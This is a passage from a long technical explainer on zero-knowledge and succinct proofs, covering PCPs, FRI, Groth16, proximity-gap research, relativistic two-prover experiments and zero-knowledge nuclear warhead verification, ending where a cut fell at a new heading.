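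The general theorem rests on two main assumptions. One is that one-message witness-indistinguishable proofs exist, which follows from several standard assumptions in cryptography. The other is Krajíček and Pudlák's 1989 conjecture that no proof system is optimal. An optimal system's shortest proof that a formula has no solution would never be much longer than the shortest one in any other system. If the conjecture holds, every system has an efficiently computable sequence of formulas like $\psi$. Protection against checkable attacks also requires that P = BPP, meaning that coin tosses do not let efficient programs decide more problems. Ilango shows that this protection requires the witness-indistinguishable proofs to exist, and that it also requires the conjecture if a certain kind of one-way function exists.

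The construction gives up deniability, because a verifier can pass the message on and it will convince the next reader equally well. Proofs with a reference string have the same limitation. The prover may also have to use a different $\psi$ for different security properties. Ilango nevertheless obtained the first one-message witness-hiding proofs in which both parties run ordinary efficient programs. The cryptographer Amit Sahai, who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography* that he considered it the most consequential paper on zero-knowledge proofs in at least a decade.

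Ilango also suggests a version based on the unproven Collatz conjecture. It says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and otherwise triple it, add 1 and halve the result. Let $\psi$ be the statement that some 128-bit number takes more than about 8,900 steps. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, an attack on the resulting proofs would amount to a proof that no such number exists, and Ilango knew of no such proof. But anyone who finds such a number can prove false statements.

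## Short proofs of long computations

Hiding a witness can make a proof enormous. The three-colouring proof for a Sudoku takes about 15 billion commitments to hide 81 digits. Other proof systems produce proofs far shorter than the witness, and checking them takes much less work than repeating the computation. Such proofs are useful even when nothing is secret. *Verification in ML* (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, 2026) describes clients who hand a computation to a service provider they cannot fully trust, and who may lack the time or hardware to redo it.

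A SNARK is a short, non-interactive argument that the prover knows a witness. In many SNARKs, the prover writes the proof so that an error in one place shows up almost everywhere, and uses a hash function to commit to that proof. Both ideas date from the early 1990s.

### Spreading an error across the whole proof

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof written so that reading a few random places is enough to catch an error. The PCP theorem, which Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy completed in 1992, states that every NP statement has such proofs. For a statement of length $n$, the verifier tosses a number of coins proportional to $\log n$ and reads a constant number of bits. A true statement has a proof that always passes, while the verifier rejects any claimed proof of a false statement with probability at least 1/2. A claimed proof of a false statement therefore passes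 128 independent tests with probability at most $1/2^{128}$.

This is surprising because an ordinary proof can have an error in a single line, and a few random reads would almost certainly miss it. PCPs avoid this problem by encoding the record of a computation as a polynomial.

Take a program that squares a number three times modulo 17. Starting from 3, it produces the record 3, 9, 13, 16. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 has these values at the points 1, 4, 16 and 13, which are the successive powers of 4:

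$$T(x) = 6 + 13x + 2x^2 + 16x^3 \pmod{17}.$$

The prover writes down the value of $T$ at all 16 nonzero points. Suppose a cheating prover changes the last number in the record from 16 to 15 and encodes the false record the same way. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, and the true and false polynomials already agree at 1, 4 and 16. They therefore differ at the other 13 points, so one wrong number out of four becomes 13 wrong values out of 16. This encoding is a Reed–Solomon code, and its rate is 1/4 because it turns four numbers into 16.

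The verifier does not know the correct polynomial, so it checks a relation instead. Multiplying a point by 4 moves to the next entry in the record, so every squaring is correct if $T(4x) = T(x)^2$ at the points 1, 4 and 16. This holds exactly when $(x-1)(x-4)(x-16)$ divides $T(4x) - T(x)^2$ without remainder. The prover writes down the values of the quotient too, here $Q(x) = 1 + 4x + 16x^3$, and the verifier checks at a random point that

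$$T(4x) - T(x)^2 = (x-1)(x-4)(x-16)\,Q(x).$$

At $x = 2$, for example, the verifier reads $T(2) = 15$, $T(8) = 15$ and $Q(2) = 1$, and both sides equal 11. If any squaring is wrong, no polynomial $Q$ makes the two sides equal everywhere. Both sides have degree at most 6, so they agree at no more than 6 of the 16 points, and a single check catches the error at least 10 times out of 16. A similar condition requires the last entry to equal the claimed output.

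Proofs for programs with a million steps work the same way, with longer polynomials and a much larger number system. But the argument assumes that the prover wrote down values of low-degree polynomials. A cheating prover could choose each value separately to satisfy the equation, so the verifier must also test that the values come from such polynomials.

### Kilian's hash tree and Micali's single message

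A PCP is quick to check, but it is longer than the ordinary proof, so sending it would defeat the purpose. If the prover instead only answered questions about the PCP, it could make up each answer after hearing the question. Kilian solved this in 1992 with a hash tree.

1. The verifier picks a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.
2. The prover writes out the PCP, hashes neighbouring pieces together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. It sends this root.
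3. The verifier sends its random coins, which determine the places it wants to read.
4. The prover sends the contents of those places, together with the neighbouring hashes on the path from each one to the root. The verifier recomputes the root and then runs the PCP test.

For a PCP of $2^{40}$ bits, about a trillion, each path has 40 hashes of 32 bytes. If each test reads three bits, 128 tests need 384 paths, or about 490 kilobytes. Doubling the length of the PCP adds only one hash to each path, about 12 kilobytes in all.

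The prover can change an answer after sending the root only by finding two inputs with the same hash, so the protocol is an argument. An extractor can recover the witness by rewinding the prover and asking for different parts of the PCP until it has enough of it, which is why extractors for short arguments need many answers.

In 1994 Micali made the protocol non-interactive with the Fiat–Shamir transformation, taking the verifier's coins from a hash of the root.

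None of this hides the witness. In the squaring example, reading $T$ at the point 4 reveals the second number of the record. Kilian hid the answers behind commitments, as Ben-Or and colleagues had done for interactive proofs. The zero-knowledge proof covers only a few hundred answers and their paths, so it stays short even when the original computation is long.

### Checking a sum with a trillion terms

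Writing out a full PCP takes too much work for most practical uses. Interaction can avoid much of that work. For example, the sum-check protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that it has correctly summed a polynomial's values over every assignment of zeros and ones to its variables. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed the protocol, which led to the proof that IP = PSPACE.

Let $g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy$, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the prover claims that they sum to 6.

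1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends the polynomial $g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 4X + 1$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 5, add up to 6.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 3. The polynomial is 13 there, so the remaining claim is that $g(3,0) + g(3,1) = 13$.
3. The prover sends $g(3,Y) = 3 + 7Y$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 10, add up to 13.
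4. The verifier picks another challenge, say 5. The polynomial gives 38, which is 4 modulo 17. The verifier computes $g(3,5)$ itself, also gets 4, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 7. The correct polynomial $4X + 1$ would fail the first check, so the prover must send another, such as $5X + 1$. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, and these meet at $X = 0$. At the challenge 3, the prover's polynomial gives 16 instead of the true 13, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum. It can send $3 + 10Y$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 16, but at the challenge 5 this gives 2. The verifier computes 4 and rejects. The prover succeeds only if one of the two challenges is a point where its line meets the correct one, which happens with probability at most 2/17.

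With two variables, the verifier can just as easily add up the four values itself. With 40 variables, the sum has more than a trillion terms. The prover still has to add them all, but the verifier checks only 40 short polynomials and computes $g$ at one point. If $g$ has degree at most 2 in each variable and the number system has $2^{128}$ elements, the verifier accepts a false sum with probability below $1/2^{121}$.

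In many applications $g$ depends on the prover's secret data, so the verifier cannot compute the last value itself. Instead, the prover commits to the data as a polynomial at the start and later proves the polynomial's value at the final point.

### Interactive oracle proofs and FRI

An interactive oracle proof (IOP) adds rounds of interaction to a PCP. In each round, the prover sends a long message and the verifier replies with random coins. The verifier reads only a few randomly chosen places in each message. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner introduced IOPs in 2016, and Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum did so independently. To turn an IOP into a single short message, the prover makes a hash tree for each long message and computes the verifier's coins with a hash function.

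The squaring example becomes an IOP once it has a test for low degree. FRI, which Ben-Sasson, Bentov, Horesh and Riabzev published in 2018, tests this by repeatedly folding the polynomial in half. To fold $T$, the prover separates its even and odd powers:

$$T(x) = (6 + 2x^2) + x\,(13 + 16x^2).$$

If we write $y$ for $x^2$, the two parts are $6 + 2y$ and $13 + 16y$. The verifier sends a random multiplier, say 3, and the prover adds three times the second part to the first, which gives $11 + 16y$. The degree has fallen from 3 to 1. The list of values has halved, from 16 to 8, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same square. Another fold, with the multiplier 5, leaves the constant 6. For a polynomial of degree just under a million, 20 folds are enough to reach a constant.

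The verifier checks the folding at random points. It reads $T(2) = 15$ and $T(-2) = 13$. Half their sum is 14, the value of the even part at $y = 4$. Their difference divided by 4 is 9 modulo 17, the value of the odd part at the same point. The folded polynomial at $y = 4$ should therefore equal $14 + 3 \times 9$, which is 7 modulo 17, and its actual value, $11 + 16 \times 4$, is also 7 modulo 17. If the original values are far from every low-degree polynomial, then almost always either the folded values are also far from every low-degree polynomial or the folding check fails at many points.

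To add zero knowledge, the prover masks $T$ with a random polynomial $R$ and uses

$$T(x) + R(x)\,(x^4 - 1).$$

The factor $x^4 - 1$ is 0 at 1, 4, 16 and 13, so the masked polynomial still has the record's values 3, 9, 13, 16 at those points. If $R$ has $k$ random coefficients, the masked polynomial's values at any $k$ other points are independent and uniformly random, so a simulator can produce them without the record. The verifier must therefore read only at other points, and $k$ must be at least the number of values it reads. The prover also adds a random polynomial before folding, so the folded versions reveal nothing either. The same approach works for sum-check, whose unmasked first message above reveals that $g(0,0) + g(0,1) = 1$.

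### Pairings and Groth16

Groth16, which Groth published in 2016, replaces the hash trees with elliptic curves. Let $[a]$ be the sum of $a$ copies of a fixed point on such a curve. Anyone can compute $[a + b]$ from $[a]$ and $[b]$, but finding $a$ from $[a]$ is a discrete logarithm problem. Some curves also have a pairing, an operation that lets anyone test whether $ab = c$ using only $[a]$, $[b]$ and $[c]$.

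The common reference string contains $[1], [\tau], [\tau^2], [\tau^3]$ and so on, for a random number $\tau$ that nobody should know. From these the prover can compute

$$[T(\tau)] = 6[1] + 13[\tau] + 2[\tau^2] + 16[\tau^3]$$

without knowing $\tau$. The verifier can then use pairings to check an equation like the one for squaring at the hidden point $\tau$. The prover cannot tailor false polynomials to a point it does not know. Groth compressed the check into one equation and the proof into three curve points, to which the prover adds random terms to hide the witness.

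A Groth16 proof has the same length however long the computation is. *Precompile Summary*, a technical reference on the blockchain Ethereum, gives sizes of 64 and 128 bytes for the two kinds of point on BN254, the curve for which Ethereum has a built-in pairing check. The proof contains two of the smaller points and one of the larger, so it is 256 bytes long.

These tiny proofs have several weaknesses. Anyone who knows $\tau$ and the other random values behind the string can forge proofs, so it matters who generates the string. Every new circuit also needs a new string. A large quantum computer could break the system on any curve, but BN254 has a more urgent problem. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that today's computers can attack the cryptography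 behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash, which uses Groth16 on BN254. The foundation urged users to withdraw their funds but said that the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets were safe.

### Proving that an ordinary program ran

The systems above require someone to express a computation as polynomial equations. A zkVM does this once for a simple processor, rather than separately for each program. A programmer writes in an ordinary language, and a compiler turns the program into the processor's instructions. The prover runs these instructions and records each step as a row containing the current instruction and the contents of the processor's registers. Fixed equations require each row to follow from the one before and every read from memory to return the value last written there. The proof shows that a given program ran and produced the stated output, and with masking it can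 keep the input private.

Long program runs are too large for a machine to prove at once. The prover therefore splits the record of the run into segments, proves each one, and then proves that a verifier program would accept all of those proofs. It can repeat this last step until one proof remains.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes one such program, which simulates a quantum circuit on 9,024 inputs, checks the results and counts the circuit's operations. A proof that the program finished without error is strong evidence that the circuit works, and the circuit can stay secret.

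The main benefit of zkVMs for Ethereum would be speed rather than secrecy, since its transactions are public. Today its validators, the computers that maintain the blockchain, re-execute every block of transactions. They could instead check a short proof that the block was executed correctly. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports a trial of the zkVM OpenVM on an Ethereum test network, where a new block appears every 12 seconds. The trial had generated more than 36,000 proofs by late October 2026, but the validators were still re-executing the blocks as well.

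OpenVM uses hash-based proofs. The Ethereum Foundation wants such proofs to fit in 300 kilobytes and have 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*. At that security level, a cheat would need about $2^{128}$ attempts. The foundation accepts 100 bits as an interim target.

| | Groth16 on BN254 | Hash-based proofs |
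|---|---|---|
| Proof size | 256 bytes | Up to 300 kilobytes (Ethereum's target) |
| Prover cost | Several curve operations for each multiplication in the circuit | Six to seven seconds per test-network block on eight RTX 5090 graphics cards (EconoTimes) |
| Verifier cost | One equation with four pairings, plus a little work for each public input | Thousands of hashes, growing slowly with the length of the computation |
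| Setup | A new reference string for each circuit, with a setup secret | A public hash function |
| Large quantum computer | Would break soundness | No efficient attack known |

Some systems use Groth16 to prove that a verifier would accept a hash-based proof. This shrinks the proof to a few hundred bytes, but anyone who can forge Groth16 proofs can then forge the final proof.

### Why short proofs need unusual assumptions

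Micali's construction relies on a random oracle. Groth proved his system secure only against attackers who combine curve points by the standard operations, without exploiting how computers represent the points. In 2011 Gentry and Wichs proved a theorem that explains why cryptographers have had to rely on such idealisations.

Gentry and Wichs showed that no black-box security proof can base a short non-interactive argument for all of NP on a falsifiable assumption, unless the assumption is false. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee can test it. For example, the assumption that nobody can factor certain numbers is falsifiable, because the referee can pick one and check any proposed factors by multiplying them. Most standard assumptions in cryptography are falsifiable. The theorem assumes that some NP problems are very hard, and it covers cheating provers who can choose their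 false statement after seeing the reference string.

A black-box security proof is a program, called a reduction, that can run any successful cheating prover and use it to break the assumption. Gentry and Wichs imagine a cheating prover with unlimited computing power that picks a false statement and searches for a passing proof that looks like an honest proof of a true one. The reduction would break the assumption using this prover. They then replace the prover with an ordinary program that picks a true statement together with a witness and proves it honestly. The reduction still works, because true and false statements look alike and a short proof contains too little information to separate them. The reduction and the ordinary program can then break the assumption efficiently, so the assumption was false.

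The argument does not apply to long proofs, so Peikert and Shiehian could base one-message zero-knowledge proofs on a standard assumption about linear equations. It also does not apply when the prover and verifier interact, and Kilian's interactive protocol needs only a hash function whose collisions are infeasible to find. For polynomial-time computations that need no witness, Choudhuri, Jain and Jin built short one-message arguments in 2021 from the same assumption that Peikert and Shiehian used.

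### The proximity-gap conjectures

Hash-based systems have relied on another unproven assumption, about Reed–Solomon codes. When FRI folds a list of values, it multiplies one half, $g$, by a random number $z$ and adds the result to the other half, $f$. A cheating prover hopes for a $z$ that makes $f + zg$ close to a low-degree polynomial even though $f$ and $g$ are not. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the property that prevents this, called a proximity gap. Roughly, if enough of the combinations $f + zg$ are close to the code, then $f$ and $g$ are both close to it too.

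"Close" means that only a small fraction of the values would have to change, and the size of that fraction determines how many places the verifier has to read. For a code of rate $\rho$, mathematicians had proved useful proximity gaps up to $1 - \sqrt{\rho}$, the Johnson radius. Many designers assumed that these gaps extended almost to $1 - \rho$, known as capacity. At rate 1/4 the Johnson radius is 1/2, so a random read misses a list of values at that distance half the time, and 128 bits of security take 128 reads. At capacity, a read would miss a quarter of the time, so 64 reads would be enough. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that nearly all hash-based SNARKs in production rely on proximity gaps, and that they fully meet their 128-bit target only if the conjectures are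 true.

In November 2025, three papers refuted the conjectures close to capacity within about a week. Four of the five researchers who had proposed the original conjecture co-wrote one of them. In *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, Crites and Stewart (2025) disproved the original conjecture and related ones behind two newer protocols, DEEP-FRI and WHIR. In *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026) later gave a simple counterexample. At a distance of about $1/\log n$ below capacity, where $n$ is the number of values, they found pairs $f$ and $g$ with more lucky multipliers than the conjecture allows.

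These results did not break the deployed systems outright. The security firm zkSecurity estimated in *Proximity Gaps* that moving to the proved region would roughly double proof sizes and verification times, with little effect on the prover. Moving only enough to avoid the refuted parameters would add just 2 to 3%. But that smaller change still relied on a conjecture, and in December 2025 Fenzi and Sanso (2025) described strong attacks that affect parameters in practical use, for codes that extend a small number system to a larger one.

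The Ethereum Foundation then offered the Proximity Prize. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the prize problems. *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, 2026), released in July, proves a result slightly beyond the Johnson radius, with an error below $1/2^{128}$ in a specific number system. In August the foundation opened a public challenge in which AI agents compete to improve the proved security of one specific code, and the proof checker Lean verifies each entry.

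The main breakthrough came in September 2026, through the related problem of list decoding, which is to determine how many low-degree polynomials can agree with a given list of values in many places, and to find them. The classical method constructs a polynomial $Q$ for which $Q(x, f(x)) = 0$ whenever $f$ is close to the list, then factors $Q$ to find every such $f$. It works up to the Johnson radius. Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng added the derivatives of $f$ as further variables, so that every close $f$ solves a differential equation. The list contains no derivatives, but a Taylor expansion relates them to the values it does contain. With this extra relation, the method works almost up to capacity.

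*Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) extends the method to prove proximity gaps at any fixed distance below capacity, for arithmetic modulo a prime. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi explain both proofs more simply in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (2026) and note that AI helped find them. The results are compatible with the counterexamples because the counterexamples' distance from capacity shrinks as the code grows.

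Jeronimo's theorem does not yet justify the parameters designers would like to use. It allows up to $n^C$ lucky multipliers, where $C$ depends on the distance from capacity, and Jeronimo does not claim that $C$ is small enough for practice. With $2^{20}$ values, even $C = 7$ would allow $2^{140}$ lucky multipliers, more than a 128-bit system contains. The largest safe distance is still unknown. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dao, Kominers, Thaler and Zheng have ruled out a comparable general bound beyond the Johnson radius for binary number systems, in which 1 + 1 = 0.

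In the same paper, from November 2026, Chiesa and colleagues improve security without going past the Johnson radius. The usual bound on the share of lucky multipliers is at least $n/q$, where $q$ is the size of the number system, and the factor $n$ can reduce security by 20 to 30 bits. They replace the single random multiplier $z$ with $\alpha + \beta x$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are random and $x$ is the position in the list. For $2^{20}$ values at rate 1/4 in a 128-bit binary system, this reduces the bound from $1/2^{108}$ to about $1/2^{122}$. The new bound also holds at larger distances than the old one, nearly up to the Johnson radius. To reach 128 bits for a complete system, designers still have to account for errors over many folds, the limited number of reads, the hash trees and the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

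## Zero knowledge that rests on physics

With a single prover, a zero-knowledge protocol for all of NP has to rely on the assumption that some problem is hard, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Researchers have replaced that assumption with a physical fact, either that two provers cannot talk to each other or that a detector records only a total.

### Two provers who cannot talk

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, gave the verifier two provers to question. The provers can agree on a strategy and share random numbers in advance, but once the questions begin, neither can send the other a message or see the other's conversation with the verifier. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects in separate rooms who have prepared a joint alibi but cannot predict the questions. (The provers are partners, unlike the competing provers in debate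 protocols.)

The second prover makes a new kind of commitment possible. The provers share a secret list of random numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. They use the next number $r$ on the list to commit to a bit $m$.

1. The verifier secretly picks $c$, which is 0 or 1, and sends it to the first prover.
2. The first prover replies with $r + m$ if $c$ is 0, or $2r + m$ if $c$ is 1, both modulo 3.
3. To open the commitment, the second prover sends $r$. The verifier subtracts $r$ or $2r$ from the first prover's reply and gets $m$.

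The reply is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever $m$ is, so the verifier learns nothing from it. To see why the provers cannot change the bit, suppose $r = 1$ and $m = 0$. The first prover replies 1 if $c$ is 0, and 2 if $c$ is 1. To open the commitment as 1 instead, the second prover would have to send 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. It has never seen $c$, so it guesses right only half the time. If the provers commit to the same bit 20 times, their chance of changing it is about one in a million.

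This commitment, unlike one between only two parties, is both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power, because the prover who opens it does not know what the verifier asked the prover who made it. Ben-Or and colleagues used it in a protocol for Hamiltonian cycles. The first prover commits to a randomly renamed graph, and the second opens either the whole graph or only the cycle. The protocol gives perfect zero knowledge for every NP statement without assuming that any problem is hard.

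The simulator plays both provers, so it knows $c$ and can open any commitment either way. It doesn't need to rewind the verifier, so the protocol stays zero knowledge when many copies run in parallel. Keeping the provers apart matters only for soundness. Provers who secretly communicate can prove false statements, but an honest pair's secret is safe even if the verifier lets them talk.

### What isolated provers can prove

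Two isolated provers can also prove more than one prover can, as far as anyone knows. MIP is the class of problems with multi-prover interactive proofs, and NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP, as *Perfect zero knowledge for quantum multiprover interactive proofs* (2019) recounts.

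For example, a short program can describe a graph with $2^{100}$ points by computing whether a line joins any two of them. Nobody could write down a colouring of this graph, but two sufficiently powerful provers could convince an ordinary computer that one exists. A single prover can adapt each answer to all the questions so far, whereas two provers have to agree about any point the verifier asks them both about, without knowing what the other has been asked. This forces them to answer almost as if they had fixed all their answers in advance, as the writer of a PCP has to. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that every multi-prover proof has a perfect zero-knowledge version, and that using more than two provers does not enlarge the class of statements that can be proved.

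The provers might also share entangled particles. Measurements on these particles can be more strongly correlated than any plan made in advance allows, however far apart the particles are, but they cannot be used to send a message. In the CHSH game, the standard example, two separated players each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. Their answers must differ if both received 1 and match otherwise. The players can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement, but about 85% with it.

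Entanglement lets provers cheat in new ways, but it also lets honest provers prove more. In 2020, Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that MIP\* = RE, where the star stands for entanglement. RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can confirm if it runs for long enough, with no limit on the time. It includes the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no program can decide in general. According to *Succinct Perfect Zero-knowledge for MIP\** (2025), two provers and one round of questions are enough to prove any "yes" answer in RE. If a program stops only after more steps than any computer could ever run, two all-powerful entangled provers could convince an ordinary computer that it stops.

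Chiesa, Forbes, Gur and Spooner first showed that all of NEXP has perfect zero-knowledge proofs in this setting, though these proofs take many rounds. The 2019 paper then showed how to convert any MIP\* protocol into a zero-knowledge one. *Two prover perfect zero knowledge for MIP\** (2024) achieves perfect zero knowledge for all of MIP\* with two provers and one round. The provers could therefore show that the program stops without revealing when.

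### Keeping the provers apart with the speed of light

These theorems assume that the provers cannot communicate. In 1999 Kent proposed enforcing this with special relativity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). If the provers are far enough apart and must answer quickly enough, neither can find out in time what the other was asked.

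*Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues, 2020; published in Nature in 2021) reports the first experiment of this kind. Two verifiers, each next to one prover, tested whether the provers knew a three-colouring of a graph. Before each round, the provers randomly swapped the colours 0, 1 and 2, then split each point's colour into two random labels that add up to it modulo 3. A point with colour 2 might get the labels 1 and 1, or 0 and 2.

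1. Each verifier sends its prover a line of the graph and asks for either the first or the second labels.
2. Each prover immediately sends those labels for the two ends of its line.
3. In one round out of five, the verifiers ask about the same line but for different labels. They later add the labels up and check that the two colours differ.
4. In the other rounds, they ask for the same labels on lines that share at least one point, and check that the provers agree about it.

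The second test stops the provers from making up labels to suit each line. Verifiers who break the rules learn no more than honest ones. A single label is random, and the verifiers get both of a point's labels only if the point appears in both questions. Two different lines share at most one point, so the verifiers see either the colour of one point or the two colours of one line, after a random swap.

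For a graph with $m$ lines, $5mk$ rounds reduce the chance of successful cheating to $e^{-k}$, provided the provers share no entanglement. The graph had 588 points and 1,097 lines, so about 550,000 rounds reduced that chance to $e^{-100}$, or about 4 in $10^{44}$. Alikhani and colleagues built the graph from small pieces known to make colouring hard, and adapted the method to keep track of a colouring as they built the graph.

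The team gave each of the 588 points a fixed list of 13 numbers and drew 13 random numbers per round, because storing a fresh random label for every point in every round would have taken too much memory. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the point's label. They chose the fixed lists so that the labels of any four points are independent, which is enough because each round reveals at most four labels.

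*Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Ma, Kon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in a JPMorgan building in Singapore with faster electronics. *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a different protocol between two buildings at Nanjing University. All the experiments used graphs of about the same size and aimed for an error of $e^{-100}$.

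| Experiment | Distance | Time light needs | Time to answer | Rounds | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alikhani and colleagues, satellite clocks | 390 m | 1,300 ns | 840 ns | about 550,000 | 2 s |
| Alikhani and colleagues, linked by fibre | 60 m | 200 ns | 192 ns | about 550,000 | 1 s |
| Ma and colleagues | 40 m | 133 ns | at most 100 ns | 600,000 | 1.4 s, with preparation and checking |
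| Weng and colleagues | 300 m | 1,000 ns | at most 940 ns, allowing for clock error | about 220,000 | 0.22 s |

The protocol is therefore fast enough for everyday use and runs on equipment that anyone can buy. Alikhani and colleagues imagine a customer inserting two chips into a cash machine with ports an arm's length apart. They think special-purpose chips could answer within the few nanoseconds this would require. Ma and colleagues propose a system in which the customer's card is one prover and the bank's own computer, at least 30 metres away, is the other.

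The timing rules out any attack in which one prover's answer depends on the other's question, even if the provers have unlimited computing power. But the verifiers have to trust their clocks and know where the provers are. Weng and colleagues point out that a prover could pretend to be in one place when it is actually next to the other prover, and that checking positions reliably is still an open problem. They also warn against correcting the measured times for known delays, because the correction might give a cheating prover extra time. In the 60-metre experiment, Alikhani and colleagues had subtracted 112 nanoseconds for delays inside the verifier's electronics. Without that correction, the answers would have come too late.

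### Provers who share entanglement

The speed-of-light limit does not stop provers from using entanglement, because entanglement cannot be used to send a signal. Ma and colleagues note that in some colouring games, entangled provers can always convince the verifier that a graph needs fewer colours than it does. Nobody knows whether entangled provers can cheat in the protocol of Alikhani and colleagues, who suspect that they cannot.

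One remedy is to add a third prover and ask it the same question as one of the other two, chosen at random. The two answers must match. This limits cheating because the more strongly two particles are entangled with each other, the less either can be entangled with a third. But the known proof requires about $2 \times 10^{18}$ rounds for the graph in the experiment. Ma and colleagues ran 600,000 rounds with three provers in about two seconds, and estimated that their system would need 220,000 years to run the required number. A newer analysis lowers that estimate to about 1,700 years. Ma and colleagues also proved a bound for a modified protocol with two provers, but it is too weak to be practical.

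Ma and colleagues argue that two ordinary provers are good enough for now, because a bank card cannot store many entangled particles for long. This is an assumption about today's technology rather than a law of physics, but it only has to hold while the protocol runs. Better quantum memories developed later would not help anyone cheat in a run that has already finished. The customer's secret does not depend on the assumption.

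Weng and colleagues claim security against entangled provers with only $2mk$ rounds. Their protocol combines the original three-colouring protocol with a larger version of the 1988 commitment. The first verifier sends a random multiplier $x$ for each point, and the first prover replies with $xy - b$, where $y$ is the point's colour and $b$ is a random number the provers share. The second prover opens the commitments for one line by revealing $y$ and $b$ at both ends. To change a colour from 2 to 1, it would have to replace $b$ with $b - x$, but it does not know $x$. Weng and colleagues relate this cheating to a version of the CHSH game that entangled players win only slightly more than half the time.

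But the proof has a gap. It assumes the provers answer from a fixed colouring, in which at least one line must be wrong, and bounds the chance of hiding that error. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that entangled provers might not follow any fixed colouring. They reply that the witness for an NP statement is by definition an ordinary string. But a false statement has no witness, and soundness has to cover cheats who never choose a colouring. Their 0.22-second result is therefore strong evidence of the protocol's speed, but weaker evidence of its security against every entangled attack.

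The team also considers it too early to use any of these protocols for identification, because nobody has shown that they are proofs of knowledge. *On the Relativistic Zero Knowledge Quantum Proofs of Knowledge* (2024) proves this property, with a knowledge error of about 1/2, for protocols with a form of special soundness, where two answers are enough to compute the witness. But for three-colouring, the extractor has to collect answers about many lines, and each measurement may disturb the provers' entangled state.

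### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Physics can also help prove claims about objects. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads and an inspector wants to be sure they are real. The inspector could compare each one with a genuine warhead by sending neutrons through both, but the images would reveal the design. Engineers have therefore tried to build information barriers, devices that make the measurement but show only a green or red light. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) explain why these devices are hard to trust. The host country has to be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure no hidden switch turns the light green.

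*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), published in Nature, proposed comparing warheads without recording images of them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe the method in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. It uses bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics, and the bubbles remain in the gel, so those from successive exposures add up.

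1. The two sides agree on a bubble count, say 1,000, which a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
2. The host secretly exposes the detectors in advance. If it expects a detector behind the warhead to gain 400 bubbles, it preloads that detector with 600.
3. The host offers two sets of detectors that it claims are equivalent. The inspector chooses which set to put behind the reference warhead and which behind the warhead under inspection.
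4. Both sides watch as each warhead receives the same dose of neutrons, and then they count the bubbles.

If the warheads match and the host was honest, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles. The counts vary randomly by about 32, but this also reveals nothing, because the variation in the sum of two such random counts depends only on the average total. An average of 600 plus 400 looks exactly like 300 plus 700. The inspector could have produced the same numbers alone, as the definition of zero knowledge requires.

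A host with a fake warhead could preload one set of detectors to match the fake, but the inspector might put that set behind the real warhead. With two objects, the host escapes detection half the time. If the host hides one fake among 25 warheads and a reference, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching it. Any mismatch also reveals part of the secret image, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

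In the first simulations, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings in a test object with lead. With 60 to 65 detectors, a simple test missed fewer than 1% of the fakes while wrongly rejecting 5% of the genuine objects.

### The laboratory test

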